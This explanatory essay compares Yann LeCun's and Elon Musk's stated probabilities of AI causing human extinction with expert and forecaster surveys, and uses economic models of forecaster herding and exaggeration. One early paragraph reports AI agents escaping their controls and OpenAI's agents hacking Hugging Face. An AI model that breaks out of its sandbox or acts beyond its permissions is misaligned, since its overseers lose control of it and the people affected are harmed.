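# Contrarian Estimates of AI Extinction Risk: Sincere Dissent or Reputational Positioning?

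## What does it mean to take a contrarian position on AI extinction risk?

People who build and study AI disagree widely about the chance that it will wipe out humanity. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, gives a range from 99% (the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy) to effectively zero (the computer scientist Yann LeCun).

On 9 September 2026, the Republican senator Ted Cruz told the hosts of *The View*, an ABC talk show, that Elon Musk had given him odds of 10% to 20% that AI destroys humanity, according to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026). LeCun, by contrast, said in an interview published by *Fortune* on 1 October that he does not worry "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, as Forlini reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026).

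LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. He spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that Oreskovic (2026) describes as a bet against the language models behind today's chatbots. Musk is chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX. In February 2026, SpaceX absorbed xAI, the maker of the Grok chatbot, according to Digital Journal's *Musk's wants to merge SpaceX and Tesla* (2026).

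*Fortune*'s headline said LeCun had "zero concerns" about human extinction. In the interview, he used those words about a narrower worry, a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped their controls, including a July hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Constantin (2026), in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, keeps the two remarks separate. LeCun dismisses both worries, so the headline isn't very unfair to him, but it shows how easily a statement about one danger can be reported as a statement about another.

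People who say what few of their colleagues would say get noticed for it, which is reason enough to ask whether they are reporting their real view or exaggerating it. Whether someone is contrarian also depends on the group they are compared with. Here, an outlier is someone whose stated estimate lies far from the peer consensus, meaning the centre of the estimates given by a named group such as lab leaders or published AI researchers. Musk's range overlaps with the one Anthropic's chief executive has given, so he may be an outlier in one group and ordinary in another.

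### What a p(doom) measures

The number Cruz quoted is what people in the field call a p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. There is also no standard way to produce the figure. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), each estimate reflects one person's judgement of how soon powerful AI will arrive, how hard it will be to align with human aims, how well governments will cope and how things might fail. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and has offered a p(doom) of his own, told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is making "a wild guess".

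Two people can quote the same p(doom) and mean different events. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes the death of every living human from an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and both from permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose meaningful influence over their future. Disempowerment need not start with a disaster. Suppose a researcher gives extinction a 2% chance and permanent disempowerment without extinction another 15%. She can truthfully report a p(doom) of 2% or 17%, and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which outcomes it includes.

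Musk has given the same range for two different events. When Cruz asked him about killer robots annihilating humanity, he said it was "20 per cent likely, maybe 10 per cent", within five to ten years. Some months earlier, at an investment conference in Riyadh, he had given a 10 to 20% chance that AI "goes bad". Reilly quotes both remarks in *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*. Annihilation is only one way for AI to go bad, so the vaguer event must be at least as likely as the specific one. Either Musk thinks nearly every bad outcome ends in extinction, or the range is a loose expression of alarm that he attaches to whatever question comes up. He also told Cruz that "extreme prosperity for all" was 80% likely. Together with the 20% for annihilation, that leaves no probability for outcomes in between, such as a collapse that some people survive.

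The time horizon matters just as much, but people tend to leave it out when they repeat the number. A Singju Post transcript dates the interview with Cruz to 17 March 2025, so Musk's five to ten years would end between 2030 and 2035. TMZ kept the horizon but placed the conversation in January, which moves the window. Guénet (2026), in *Pour Elon Musk, l'IA a 10 à 20% de chance de détruire*, told readers in Benin that Musk saw a 10 to 20% risk of AI ending humanity "un jour" (some day).

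If the risk of extinction from AI were the same every year, a 20% chance within ten years would mean a chance of 1 − 0.8^7.5, or about 81%, over the 75 years from 2025 to 2100. A 20% chance by 2100 would mean about 3% in the first ten years. Constant risk is a crude assumption, since many people who worry about AI expect the danger to rise sharply once machines match the full range of human abilities. Still, "20% some day" is a much milder forecast than "20% in ten years".

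Estimates also differ in whether they are conditional. One person may state the chance of extinction outright, while another states the chance of extinction if someone builds AI far more capable than people. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that such a system will be built this century, and a 20% chance of extinction if it is, has a p(doom) of 20% with the condition and 10% without it (ignoring any danger from weaker systems). *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* concludes that estimates with different conditions, horizons or endpoints cannot be combined directly. Informal lists of p(doom) figures encourage readers to average them anyway, but the result does not estimate the probability of any specific outcome.

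The forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, is better specified because it gives an event, a date and a cause. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the site's mean estimate for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 was 5%, with AI contributing about three of those five percentage points. But even careful authors can substitute one event for another. The same paper also lists the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six as a probability of extinction by 2100. In his book *The Precipice*, Ord gave that figure for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years, which includes unrecoverable collapse as well as extinction.

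LeCun is harder to place on this scale because not worrying "at all" is an attitude rather than a probability. Someone might not worry because they think extinction is nearly impossible, very distant, or easy for competent engineers to prevent. LeCun took the last view of the rogue agents, saying that they were "totally preventable" and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were badly designed. Some sceptics go further and refuse to give a probability at all. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which collects arguments from speakers on AI risk, includes the claim that a valid probability requires past occurrences and a known mechanism, and that AI doom has neither. Recording such a sceptic's estimate as 0% would misreport their position.

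### Honest forecasts, herding and anti-herding

Suppose two people mean the same event and the same time horizon, but one of them still gives an estimate far from everyone else's. Economists who study forecasters have terms for the possible reasons, which a simple example set in a kitchen can explain.

A woman is about to have her kitchen rebuilt and asks her friends whether the job will run late. They all know that this builder runs late on about 30% of his jobs. That is *public information*, which everyone involved already has, and the models represent it as a shared starting estimate called the prior. One friend, a plumber, has looked under the floor and found corroded pipes that none of the others has seen. This is his *private signal*, the evidence or insight that one expert has and the others lack.

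Suppose pipes like these turn up in 60% of the jobs that run late and 20% of the jobs that finish on time. They are three times as common in late jobs, so he should triple the odds that this job runs late, from 30 to 70 to 90 to 70, which is a probability of about 56%. If he tells his friend 56%, he has given her his *honest forecast*, the estimate an expert reaches by correctly weighing the public information and the private signal, and then reports unchanged.

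He might not say 56%. If everyone around him is saying 30% and he dislikes sounding alarmist, he might say 40%. This is *herding*, which means stating an estimate closer to the consensus than one's honest forecast. Or he might say 80%, which is *anti-herding*, or exaggeration, because it is further from the consensus than his honest forecast. If he exaggerates to look independent, talented or unusually expert, the term is *reputational differentiation*.

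Herding and exaggeration are both departures from the forecaster's honest forecast, not from the consensus, and most of the confusion about contrarians comes from mixing up the two. At 56%, the plumber is nearly double his friends' figure, but he isn't exaggerating. Even 80% could be honest if he had found something about nine times as common in late jobs as in punctual ones. If he said 40%, he would be understating what he believes, though he would still be the gloomiest person in the room. Similarly, an AI researcher who privately thinks extinction is more likely than not, but says 25% so that people will take her seriously, is herding even though she would look like an outlier in most company.

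Listeners cannot see the speaker's honest forecast. The friends hear "80%" and know their own estimate is 30%, but they have not been under the floor to check.

People can also exaggerate without wanting to impress anyone. If the plumber forgets the builder's record and reasons from the pipes alone, as though late and punctual jobs were equally common to begin with, he arrives at 75% and believes it. His figure is further from the consensus than the evidence warrants because he is overconfident, not because he is showing off. Whether a contrarian means what he says is therefore a separate question from whether he has weighed his evidence well.

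Other people's estimates are also evidence, at least when those people have looked at something themselves. If an electrician has checked the wiring and puts the chance of delay at 15%, the plumber should lower his estimate of 56% somewhat. An honest expert whose estimate remains far from those of informed colleagues after he hears them must think that his evidence is better than theirs, or that they are all relying on the same few facts.

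Models that assume forecasters share a starting estimate and the same public information fit AI extinction risk only loosely. Nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, so there is no track record to start from, and the starting estimate is disputed. Public information may also be less widely shared than the models assume. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Two such experts can disagree widely because one has read arguments the other has never encountered, even if neither has private information.

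### Four explanations of an outlying estimate

When a prominent person states a p(doom) far from that of his peers, four explanations deserve a hearing:

- Sincere disagreement: he has different evidence, or reads the common evidence differently, and reports where it leads him.
- Reputational exaggeration: he overstates his distance from the others in order to stand out or look talented.
- Commercial or political interest: the estimate helps his company, his investors or his cause.
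- Selection by the media: he means what he says, and the public hears him because journalists and producers seek out people with extreme views.

Sincere disagreement is the most plainly supported explanation for contrarian estimates, because the dispute is substantive. *The Economics of p(doom)*, drawing on the survey of experts, describes two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Someone who starts from the first view will find a low p(doom) obvious and needs no ulterior motive to say so.

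People in this debate tend to point to each other's interests. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and said of the AI leaders who warn of one that they "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", as Hong reported in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (2026). LeCun has told people not to listen to chief executives because they have "a vested interest" in making their products seem powerful, according to Capacity's *‘Don’t listen to CEOs’* (2026). But Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on, and it is among the backers who put $1.03 billion into LeCun's own company. Musk warns about AI even though it earned SpaceX $7.56 billion in a single quarter, more than its Starlink satellite service, by the figures in Gerut's *Elon Musk says Tesla and SpaceX are weighing a $3.5 trillion merger* (2026). His warnings might advertise the power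 of his product or frighten off his customers. LeCun takes the second view of such talk from other executives, and told Forlini that it was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Almost everyone with a well-known p(doom) has a stake in AI, so pointing out that stake does little to help a listener judge their estimate.

Unlike the other three, selection by the media requires nothing of the speaker. Cruz brought up Musk's eighteen-month-old figure because Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, was getting heavy news coverage for saying that people at the leading labs "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained at the time that Coxon had become "the media darling of the moment" and that the media too rarely separate what such a witness knows from what he is guessing. *No, Anderson Cooper,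 AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) is an opinion piece and doesn't measure who gets airtime. But the mechanism is plausible, because a producer who can book only one guest has little reason to choose someone who puts the risk at 4% and wants to define his terms.

These explanations can all be true at once. The plumber may really have found bad pipes, raised his estimate from 56% to 80% because he enjoys being the one who knows, and hoped to get the repair work. His forecast may also be the only one the neighbours hear about.

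## How far do LeCun and Musk stand from their peers?

Musk's estimate of 10 to 20% is ordinary among people who run AI laboratories and fairly low among people who work on AI safety. It is high compared with the typical AI researcher's estimate, and very high compared with those of superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. LeCun's estimate is below the typical estimate in each of these groups, although plenty of individual researchers agree with him.

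### What prominent people have said

Few heads of AI labs have given a number. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on a 10 to 25% chance of civilisation-scale catastrophe. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has warned of extinction without giving a range, and *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) lists him only as above 0%. Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, says only that the odds are "not zero" in *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out* (Royle, 2026). When people compare Musk's number with those of "the lab leaders", they are mostly comparing it with Amodei's.

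Researchers spoke more openly in September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected posts by lab employees, including one by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported a figure from Neel Nanda, a research scientist at DeepMind. Constantin's *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (2026) reported a new estimate that Hinton gave the BBC.

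Two higher figures followed. Irving (2026), the former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gave one in the essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. The safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic gave the other, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026).

| Speaker | Date | Figure | Event, as worded or reported | Horizon | Source |
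|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | listed 2025 | below 0.01% | "doom", undefined | none given | *The AI Risk Spectrum* |
| Elon Musk | March 2025 | 10–20% | killer robots annihilate humanity | 5–10 years | Reilly |
| Dario Amodei | 2023 | 10–25% | "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | none given | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
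| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | the future goes "really, really badly" | none given | Royle |
| Jensen Huang | 2026 | 0% | AI doomsday | none given | Hong |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 2024 | 10–20% | human extinction | 30 years | Royle |
| Geoffrey Hinton | September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI wipes out humanity | 10 years | Constantin |
| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | 20% | "it turns out catastrophic" | none given | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
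| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Zeteo |
| Neel Nanda | September 2026 | at least 10% | human extinction | none given | The Jerusalem Post |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | about 50% | "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI | none; the next 2–10 years decide | Irving |
| Nikola Jurkovic | November 2026 | 50% | "risk to humanity" | by 2030 | Deccan Chronicle |
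| Dan Hendrycks | listed 2026 | above 80% | human extinction | none given | Shendruk |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | listed 2026 | above 95% | human extinction | none given | Shendruk |
| Roman Yampolskiy | listed 2026 | 99.99% | existential catastrophe | none given | Axios |

Second-hand lists are unreliable on details. Yampolskiy's estimate has been published as 99%, 99.9% and 99.99%, and Musk's upper bound is sometimes given as 30%. Shendruk quotes Hubinger correctly on "the next decade" but a few lines later restates his claim as a forecast for 2030, which more than halves the time he allowed.

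Hinton also has two published figures. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%, far above the 10 to 20% that journalists usually quote. He has said that his own impression is above 50%, but that he lowers his estimate to that range because other experts think the risk is smaller. He may be giving their evidence appropriate weight, or he may be herding.

Some experts decline to give a number even when they are alarmed. Paul Christiano, a veteran safety researcher whom older lists put at 46%, spoke in September of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). There is also reason to distrust the middle of the published estimates. Coxon wrote in his resignation post that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press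 to sound sensible". If he is right, the lab leaders' private consensus is higher than their public one, and Musk's estimate may be below it.

### What larger groups say

The largest body of evidence on researchers' views comes from AI Impacts, a research project that has surveyed the field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The team asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%.

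The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, went back to the same data and found that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A group that dispersed has a centre, but hardly a consensus. (Kauk also put the question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered tightly around 10%. He thinks they probably echo what people have published, so they don't count as another set of peers.)

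The wording of the question also affected the answers. The team used three versions, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives medians of 5% for two of them and 10% for the other. The 10% version asked specifically about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. That event is narrower than "future AI advances" causing the same outcome, so it cannot be more likely, yet its median estimate was higher. The third version added a limit of 100 years and had a mean of 14.4%. Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

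AI Impacts has since published a further round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, conducted in 2024, but Kauk's November 2026 comparison still uses the 2023 extinction answers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reports a more recent survey, in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That is a policy view that someone with a p(doom) of 3% could hold.

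Superforecasters are much less worried about extinction from AI than AI experts are. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament with 169 forecasters and subject experts. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives median estimates of 6% among the experts and 1% among the superforecasters for the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

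The Institute later brought together 22 people with opposing views to debate the risk. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned experts put the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures, from a panel polled between 19 May and 10 June 2026, are for AI killing more than 10% of the people alive within a five-year period, a milder event than extinction. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the probability of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow, with AI as a capable assistant, and 10% if it is rapid, with AI matching or beating the best humans at mental and physical work. Since extinction would also kill more than 10% of people, the median for extinction within such a period can't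 exceed these figures if each expert's estimates are consistent.

The people who attended a February 2026 summit on existential risk are at the worried end. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives results for the 59 whose answers the organisers published. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. One respondent put the chance of extinction alone below 10%. Commenters pointed out that the organisers had invited people largely from one intellectual circle, and the organisers agreed that the sample leans towards concern.

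Selection can push a group's average even higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% when asked an adapted version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. Musk's estimate is below that mean.

### The distances in log-odds

Estimates of 0.01% and 1% look almost identical on a chart that runs to 100%, though the second is a hundred times the first. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), make such differences visible: 50% becomes 0, 10% becomes −2.20, 1% becomes −4.60 and 0.01% becomes −9.21. A gap of 0.69 means one person's odds are double another's, and a gap of 2.30 means they are ten times as large.

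The calculation below uses the middle of the range on this scale for Musk, Amodei and Hinton. Musk's midpoint is odds of one to six, or about 14%. For LeCun, the calculation uses 0.01%, the upper limit in the published list. A plus sign means the man is more worried than the group.

| Peer group | Group's centre | Log-odds | Musk's distance | LeCun's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, 2026 (median) | 25% | −1.10 | −0.69 | −8.11 |
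| Fellow laureates (Hinton and Bengio) | 17% | −1.59 | −0.20 | −7.62 |
| Lab leaders (Amodei) | 16% | −1.65 | −0.14 | −7.56 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | 16.2% | −1.64 | −0.15 | −7.57 |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | 5% | −2.94 | +1.15 | −6.27 |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress (median) | 10% | −2.20 | +0.41 | −7.01 |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress (median) | 2% | −3.89 | +2.10 | −5.32 |
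| Superforecasters, 2022 (median) | 0.38% | −5.57 | +3.78 | −3.64 |

Musk's odds are about three times those of the median researcher, and LeCun's are about one five-hundredth of them. In ratio terms, the superforecasters' odds are almost exactly halfway between the two men's. Someone who trusts forecasting records over technical expertise should therefore find Musk's estimate about as strange as LeCun's, or stranger if the better guide is the 0.12% estimate from the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration.

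Whether LeCun or Musk appears further from his peers depends largely on the scale. In percentage points, LeCun is 5 points below the median researcher and Musk is 5 to 15 points above, so Musk is at least as far out. Log-odds suit the question better if the speakers really distinguish one chance in a hundred from one in ten thousand, but probably few of them do when predicting an unprecedented event.

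LeCun's entry is also the least certain number in the table. Axios quotes him as saying that any guess would be a wild one and that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", which gives an upper bound only if we know how likely he thinks nuclear war is. If his estimate were 0.1%, every distance in his column would shrink by 2.3. At 1%, he would be slightly more worried than the superforecasters, and at exactly zero, the distances would be infinite.

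People's estimates of small probabilities can vary greatly depending on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the Institute in which respondents who answered in percentages gave human extinction by 2100 a median probability of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of a lightning strike, gave about 1 in 15 million. The gap is 13.6 in log-odds, wider than any in the table. The size of LeCun's disagreement with his peers is therefore uncertain, although its direction is clear.

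### Is Musk an outlier?

Musk's estimate alone does not set him apart from his peers. It matches Hinton's, overlaps with Amodei's and is slightly below the researchers' mean. More than a third of published researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The match with Hinton is weaker support, though, because Musk said he probably agreed with Hinton when he gave his range in 2024, so their estimates are not two independent pieces of evidence.

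Musk stands further from his peers when judged by his remark to Cruz, which concerned the annihilation of humanity within five to ten years. Amodei's range covers any civilisation-scale catastrophe and has no date, while Hinton's covered thirty years. Assuming rapid progress, the Institute's 2026 panel put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity at 1% by 2030 and 5% by 2050. Musk's period ends between those dates, so his odds of annihilation are somewhere between three and sixteen times the panel's odds of a much less severe event. If progress is slow, the panel's figures fall to 0.08% and 1%, which puts Musk much further from the panel.

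So in March 2025 Musk's timing was more unusual than his percentage. His timing had become less unusual by September 2026, when Hubinger was giving more than 10% within a decade and Hinton was calling 10% over the same period reasonable. Musk was still not typical of AI researchers, but Hubinger and Hinton both work, or have worked, at the centre of the field. If Musk meant only that AI "goes bad", as he said in Riyadh, his estimate was always typical of lab heads.

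### Who agrees with LeCun?

Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, put the odds of extinction at about two thousand times his estimate. But three people are a tiny peer group, and winning the same prize doesn't guarantee that they have independent evidence about extinction.

Others elsewhere share LeCun's skepticism. Huang's estimate of 0% is even lower, though he doesn't do AI research. In 2015, Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Marcus also denies that AI will kill everyone, but he is an odd ally for LeCun because he has spent years accusing the industry of recklessness.

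Anonymous survey answers are better evidence of how many researchers share LeCun's view than a list of famous names. In Kauk's reanalysis, the fifth percentile of researchers' answers is 0%, so at least about 66 of the 1,321 gave zero or a figure that rounds to it. LeCun's view is a minority position, held by perhaps one published researcher in twenty and possibly more. Grace and colleagues also found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But that is a much weaker claim than LeCun's, because 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as extinction.

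Other critics reject attempts to estimate the risk at all. Shendruk quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge to make their hunches about extinction more credible than anyone else's. They share LeCun's impatience with doom forecasts, but their argument counts against a confident estimate of 0.01% as much as one of 20%.

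### How the consensus has moved since 2014

Musk began warning about AI early, telling an audience at MIT in 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon". The physicist Stephen Hawking issued a similar warning that year, but neither man was an AI researcher, and few AI researchers spoke that way in public.

Experts were less dismissive in private. In 2012 and 2013, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) polled four groups of experts, some of them from conferences on human-level AI. Respondents put the chance that superintelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. Those outcomes include far more than extinction, and the sample favoured people who already took the subject seriously. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that experts thought Musk's claims absurd.

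The AI Impacts surveys give a steadier measure because they repeated a question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms humans at every task. The median estimate for the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was 5% in 2016 (352 respondents), 2022 (738) and 2023 (2,778). Musk gave no percentage in 2014, but if he already had 10 to 20% in mind, he was about as far from the median researcher in 2016 as in 2023.

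More prominent people began to talk publicly about extinction risk. In 2023 Hinton left Google to speak freely about the risks, and Bengio gave his 20% estimate. The same year, Altman, Amodei and hundreds of others signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence that ranks the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. By autumn 2026, lab employees were posting double-digit estimates under their own names. Musk had been one of a few famous people who talked about extinction, and he became one of many without changing his opinion.

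LeCun, by contrast, has become more of an outlier without changing his position. Before 2023, his dismissal of extinction risk set him apart from Musk and a small circle of safety researchers, and since then it has also set him apart from both of his fellow laureates. The gap with Hinton has probably grown again. Hinton now calls 10% over ten years "not unreasonable", whereas his earlier estimate of 10 to 20% over thirty years would imply 3.5 to 7% over the first ten if the risk were the same every year.

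## Why would forecasters who compete to be right exaggerate their differences?

Anyone who suspects LeCun or Musk of exaggerating needs to explain what either man would gain by it. Economists have worked out some of the clearest explanations by studying people who forecast growth, inflation and company earnings.

These forecasters compete in public, where they gain a lot from being right when hardly anyone else is and lose little by being wrong. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) describes how the *Wall Street Journal* ran a separate article on the most accurate economist in its survey, while the publisher of the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* held an annual dinner in the winner's honour. Reporters had good reason not to embarrass whoever came last, because the surveys depended on firms taking part for free.

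### A contest with one prize

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) models this situation. A large number of forecasters predict a quantity x, such as next year's growth rate. Their shared prior is a bell curve centred on μ, with precision ν. (Precision is one divided by the variance, so a high ν means that public information already leaves little uncertainty about x.) Each forecaster also has a private signal s, which equals x plus a random error of her own and has precision τ. They all publish at the same time, and the forecaster whose prediction is closest to x wins once x is known.

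The honest forecast is a weighted average of the private signal and the prior:

honest forecast = τ/(τ+ν) × s + ν/(τ+ν) × μ

If the private signal is as precise as the public information, the forecast should be halfway between μ and s. If the signal is nine times as precise, the forecast should be nine-tenths of the way from μ to s.

We can apply the model to p(doom) by treating x as a log-odds. Suppose everyone in a field starts from a consensus of 10%, and τ and ν both equal 1. Private evidence alone would lead one expert, the doubter, to 0.1% and another, the pessimist, to 70%. Each expert's honest forecast is halfway, in log-odds, between the consensus and their own evidence, which is about 1.0% for the doubter and 34% for the pessimist. This is only an illustration. Nobody ever observes a "true" log-odds of extinction the way economists eventually observe a growth rate, and the incentives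 may change when no outcome will settle the argument.

With so many contestants, somebody will always be almost exactly right. A forecaster therefore wins only if she hits x precisely, and she splits the prize with everyone else who hits it. Her expected reward is

(chance that x equals her forecast) ÷ (number of forecasters who are right if it does)

Suppose everyone else is honest and the doubter considers going slightly below her 1.0%. Her bell curve peaks at 1.0% and is almost flat there, so a small step down hardly changes her chance of being right. But the number of people she would have to share with falls steeply as she moves lower. Her honest rivals all give some weight to the same 10%, so few of them would be right if the answer turned out to be near 1%.

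If she moves her forecast by 0.1 in log-odds, from 1.04% to 0.95%, her chance of being right falls by about 1% of its value, while the number of people sharing the prize falls by about a fifth. A step twice as large lowers her chance by about 4% and the number of sharers by almost two-fifths. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe this as a second-order loss set against a first-order gain. For a small step, the loss grows with the square of the step and the gain grows in proportion to the step, so some exaggeration always raises her expected winnings when the others are honest.

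How far she should exaggerate depends on what her rivals do. If they are honest, and τ and ν are equal, she does best to ignore the consensus and report 0.1%. But her rivals can reason the same way, and if they all reported their raw signals, their forecasts would cluster around the truth wherever it was, leaving no part of the scale less crowded than another. She would then do best to report her honest 1.0%. So neither honest forecasts from everyone nor raw signals from everyone would be stable, because in each case a forecaster could gain by changing her report.

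The contest settles at a point in between, an equilibrium in which nobody can do better by changing alone. If her rivals put weight A on their signals, a forecaster's best weight on her own is τ/[τ + ν − τ(1−A)²/A²], as long as the bottom of that fraction is positive. In equilibrium everyone uses the same weight, C, so A and the best reply must both equal C. The condition simplifies to (1−C)τ = C²ν, and its positive solution is

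C = (√(τ² + 4ντ) − τ) / 2ν

The honest weight, H, solves a similar equation, (1−H)τ = Hν. Squaring a fraction makes it smaller, so C must be larger than H for its equation to balance. C can't reach 1, because the left side would be zero while the right side stayed positive. Contestants therefore give their private evidence too much weight, but they never ignore the consensus entirely.

When τ and ν are equal, C is about 0.618, compared with an honest weight of 0.5. The doubter says 0.6% instead of 1.0%, and the pessimist says 42% instead of 34%. These exaggerations are modest, since about four-fifths of each expert's distance from the consensus, measured in log-odds, is sincere.

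The result depends on contestants having equally good evidence. Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024), in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions*, studied contests over many yes-or-no events in which one forecaster knew far more than the rest. She improved her chance of winning by moving her forecasts towards her rivals', because this made her less likely to lose her lead through bad luck, even though it lowered her average score. Monroe and colleagues compare her to a sports team that is ahead and slows the game down, whereas a team that is behind tries long shots. On this reasoning, an expert who is clearly ahead of the field has less to gain from exaggeration than one who needs luck to win.

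### Why an expert might shade towards the consensus

A prize for coming closest is a crude way to reward forecasters. A more careful employer or client will compare the forecast with the outcome to infer how good the expert's private information was. Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse this case too, and find that it gives forecasters an incentive to play down their differences instead. They assume that the expert knows no more about her own ability than her audience does, and that the audience believes her forecast is honest.

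An honest forecaster combines her private signal with public information in known proportions, so the audience can work out her signal from her forecast. Once the outcome is known, they will think her talented if her signal was close to it.

The doubter's signal was 0.1%, but her best guess is 1.0%, because she knows that a signal so far from the prior probably contains a large error. If she honestly reports 1.0%, her audience will infer that her signal was 0.1%, which she expects to look like poor evidence once the truth is known. She would rather they thought her signal was 1.0%. An honest expert with that signal would move halfway from the 10% prior to 1.0%, so she reports 3.3%. By the same reasoning, the pessimist wants his audience to think his signal was 34%, so he reports 19%.

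Both apply the honest weight twice, so the weight on their signals is (τ/(τ+ν))², or a quarter in this example. This is herding in the sense used earlier, but nobody is copying anyone, since the doubter would shade her forecast in the same way if she were the only forecaster. An expert who knows her own ability has a reason to exaggerate instead, because the honest forecasts of better-informed people vary more widely around the prior.

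This shading stops working once the audience expects it. If listeners corrected for it, the doubter would have a reason to shade further, and Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that in equilibrium no audience can recover the whole signal. Experts can still send a vaguer message that listeners have reason to believe. In the simplest case, the expert says only whether her evidence lies above or below the prior. With τ and ν both at 1, listeners would treat "below" as roughly 6% and "above" as roughly 16%. The doubter, with her evidence for 0.1%, would then say the same thing as a colleague whose evidence pointed to 9%. These vague forecasts don't lean either way, unlike the precise ones a naive audience hears, which lean towards the consensus. Executives who will say only that the risk is "not zero" are vaguer still, although they may have other reasons, such as legal advice.

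### When an expert wants both to win and to look well informed

Most experts probably care about both rewards. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2011), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine them in a single payoff, with a number θ for the strength of the reputational motive relative to the contest motive. At θ = 0 only the contest matters. The equilibrium weight on the private signal becomes

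α(θ) = (√(τ² + 4ντ − 8θν²/(τ+ν)) − τ) / 2ν

At θ = 0 the term containing θ disappears and α equals C. As θ rises, α falls, and it passes through the honest weight when

θ = τν / 2(τ+ν)

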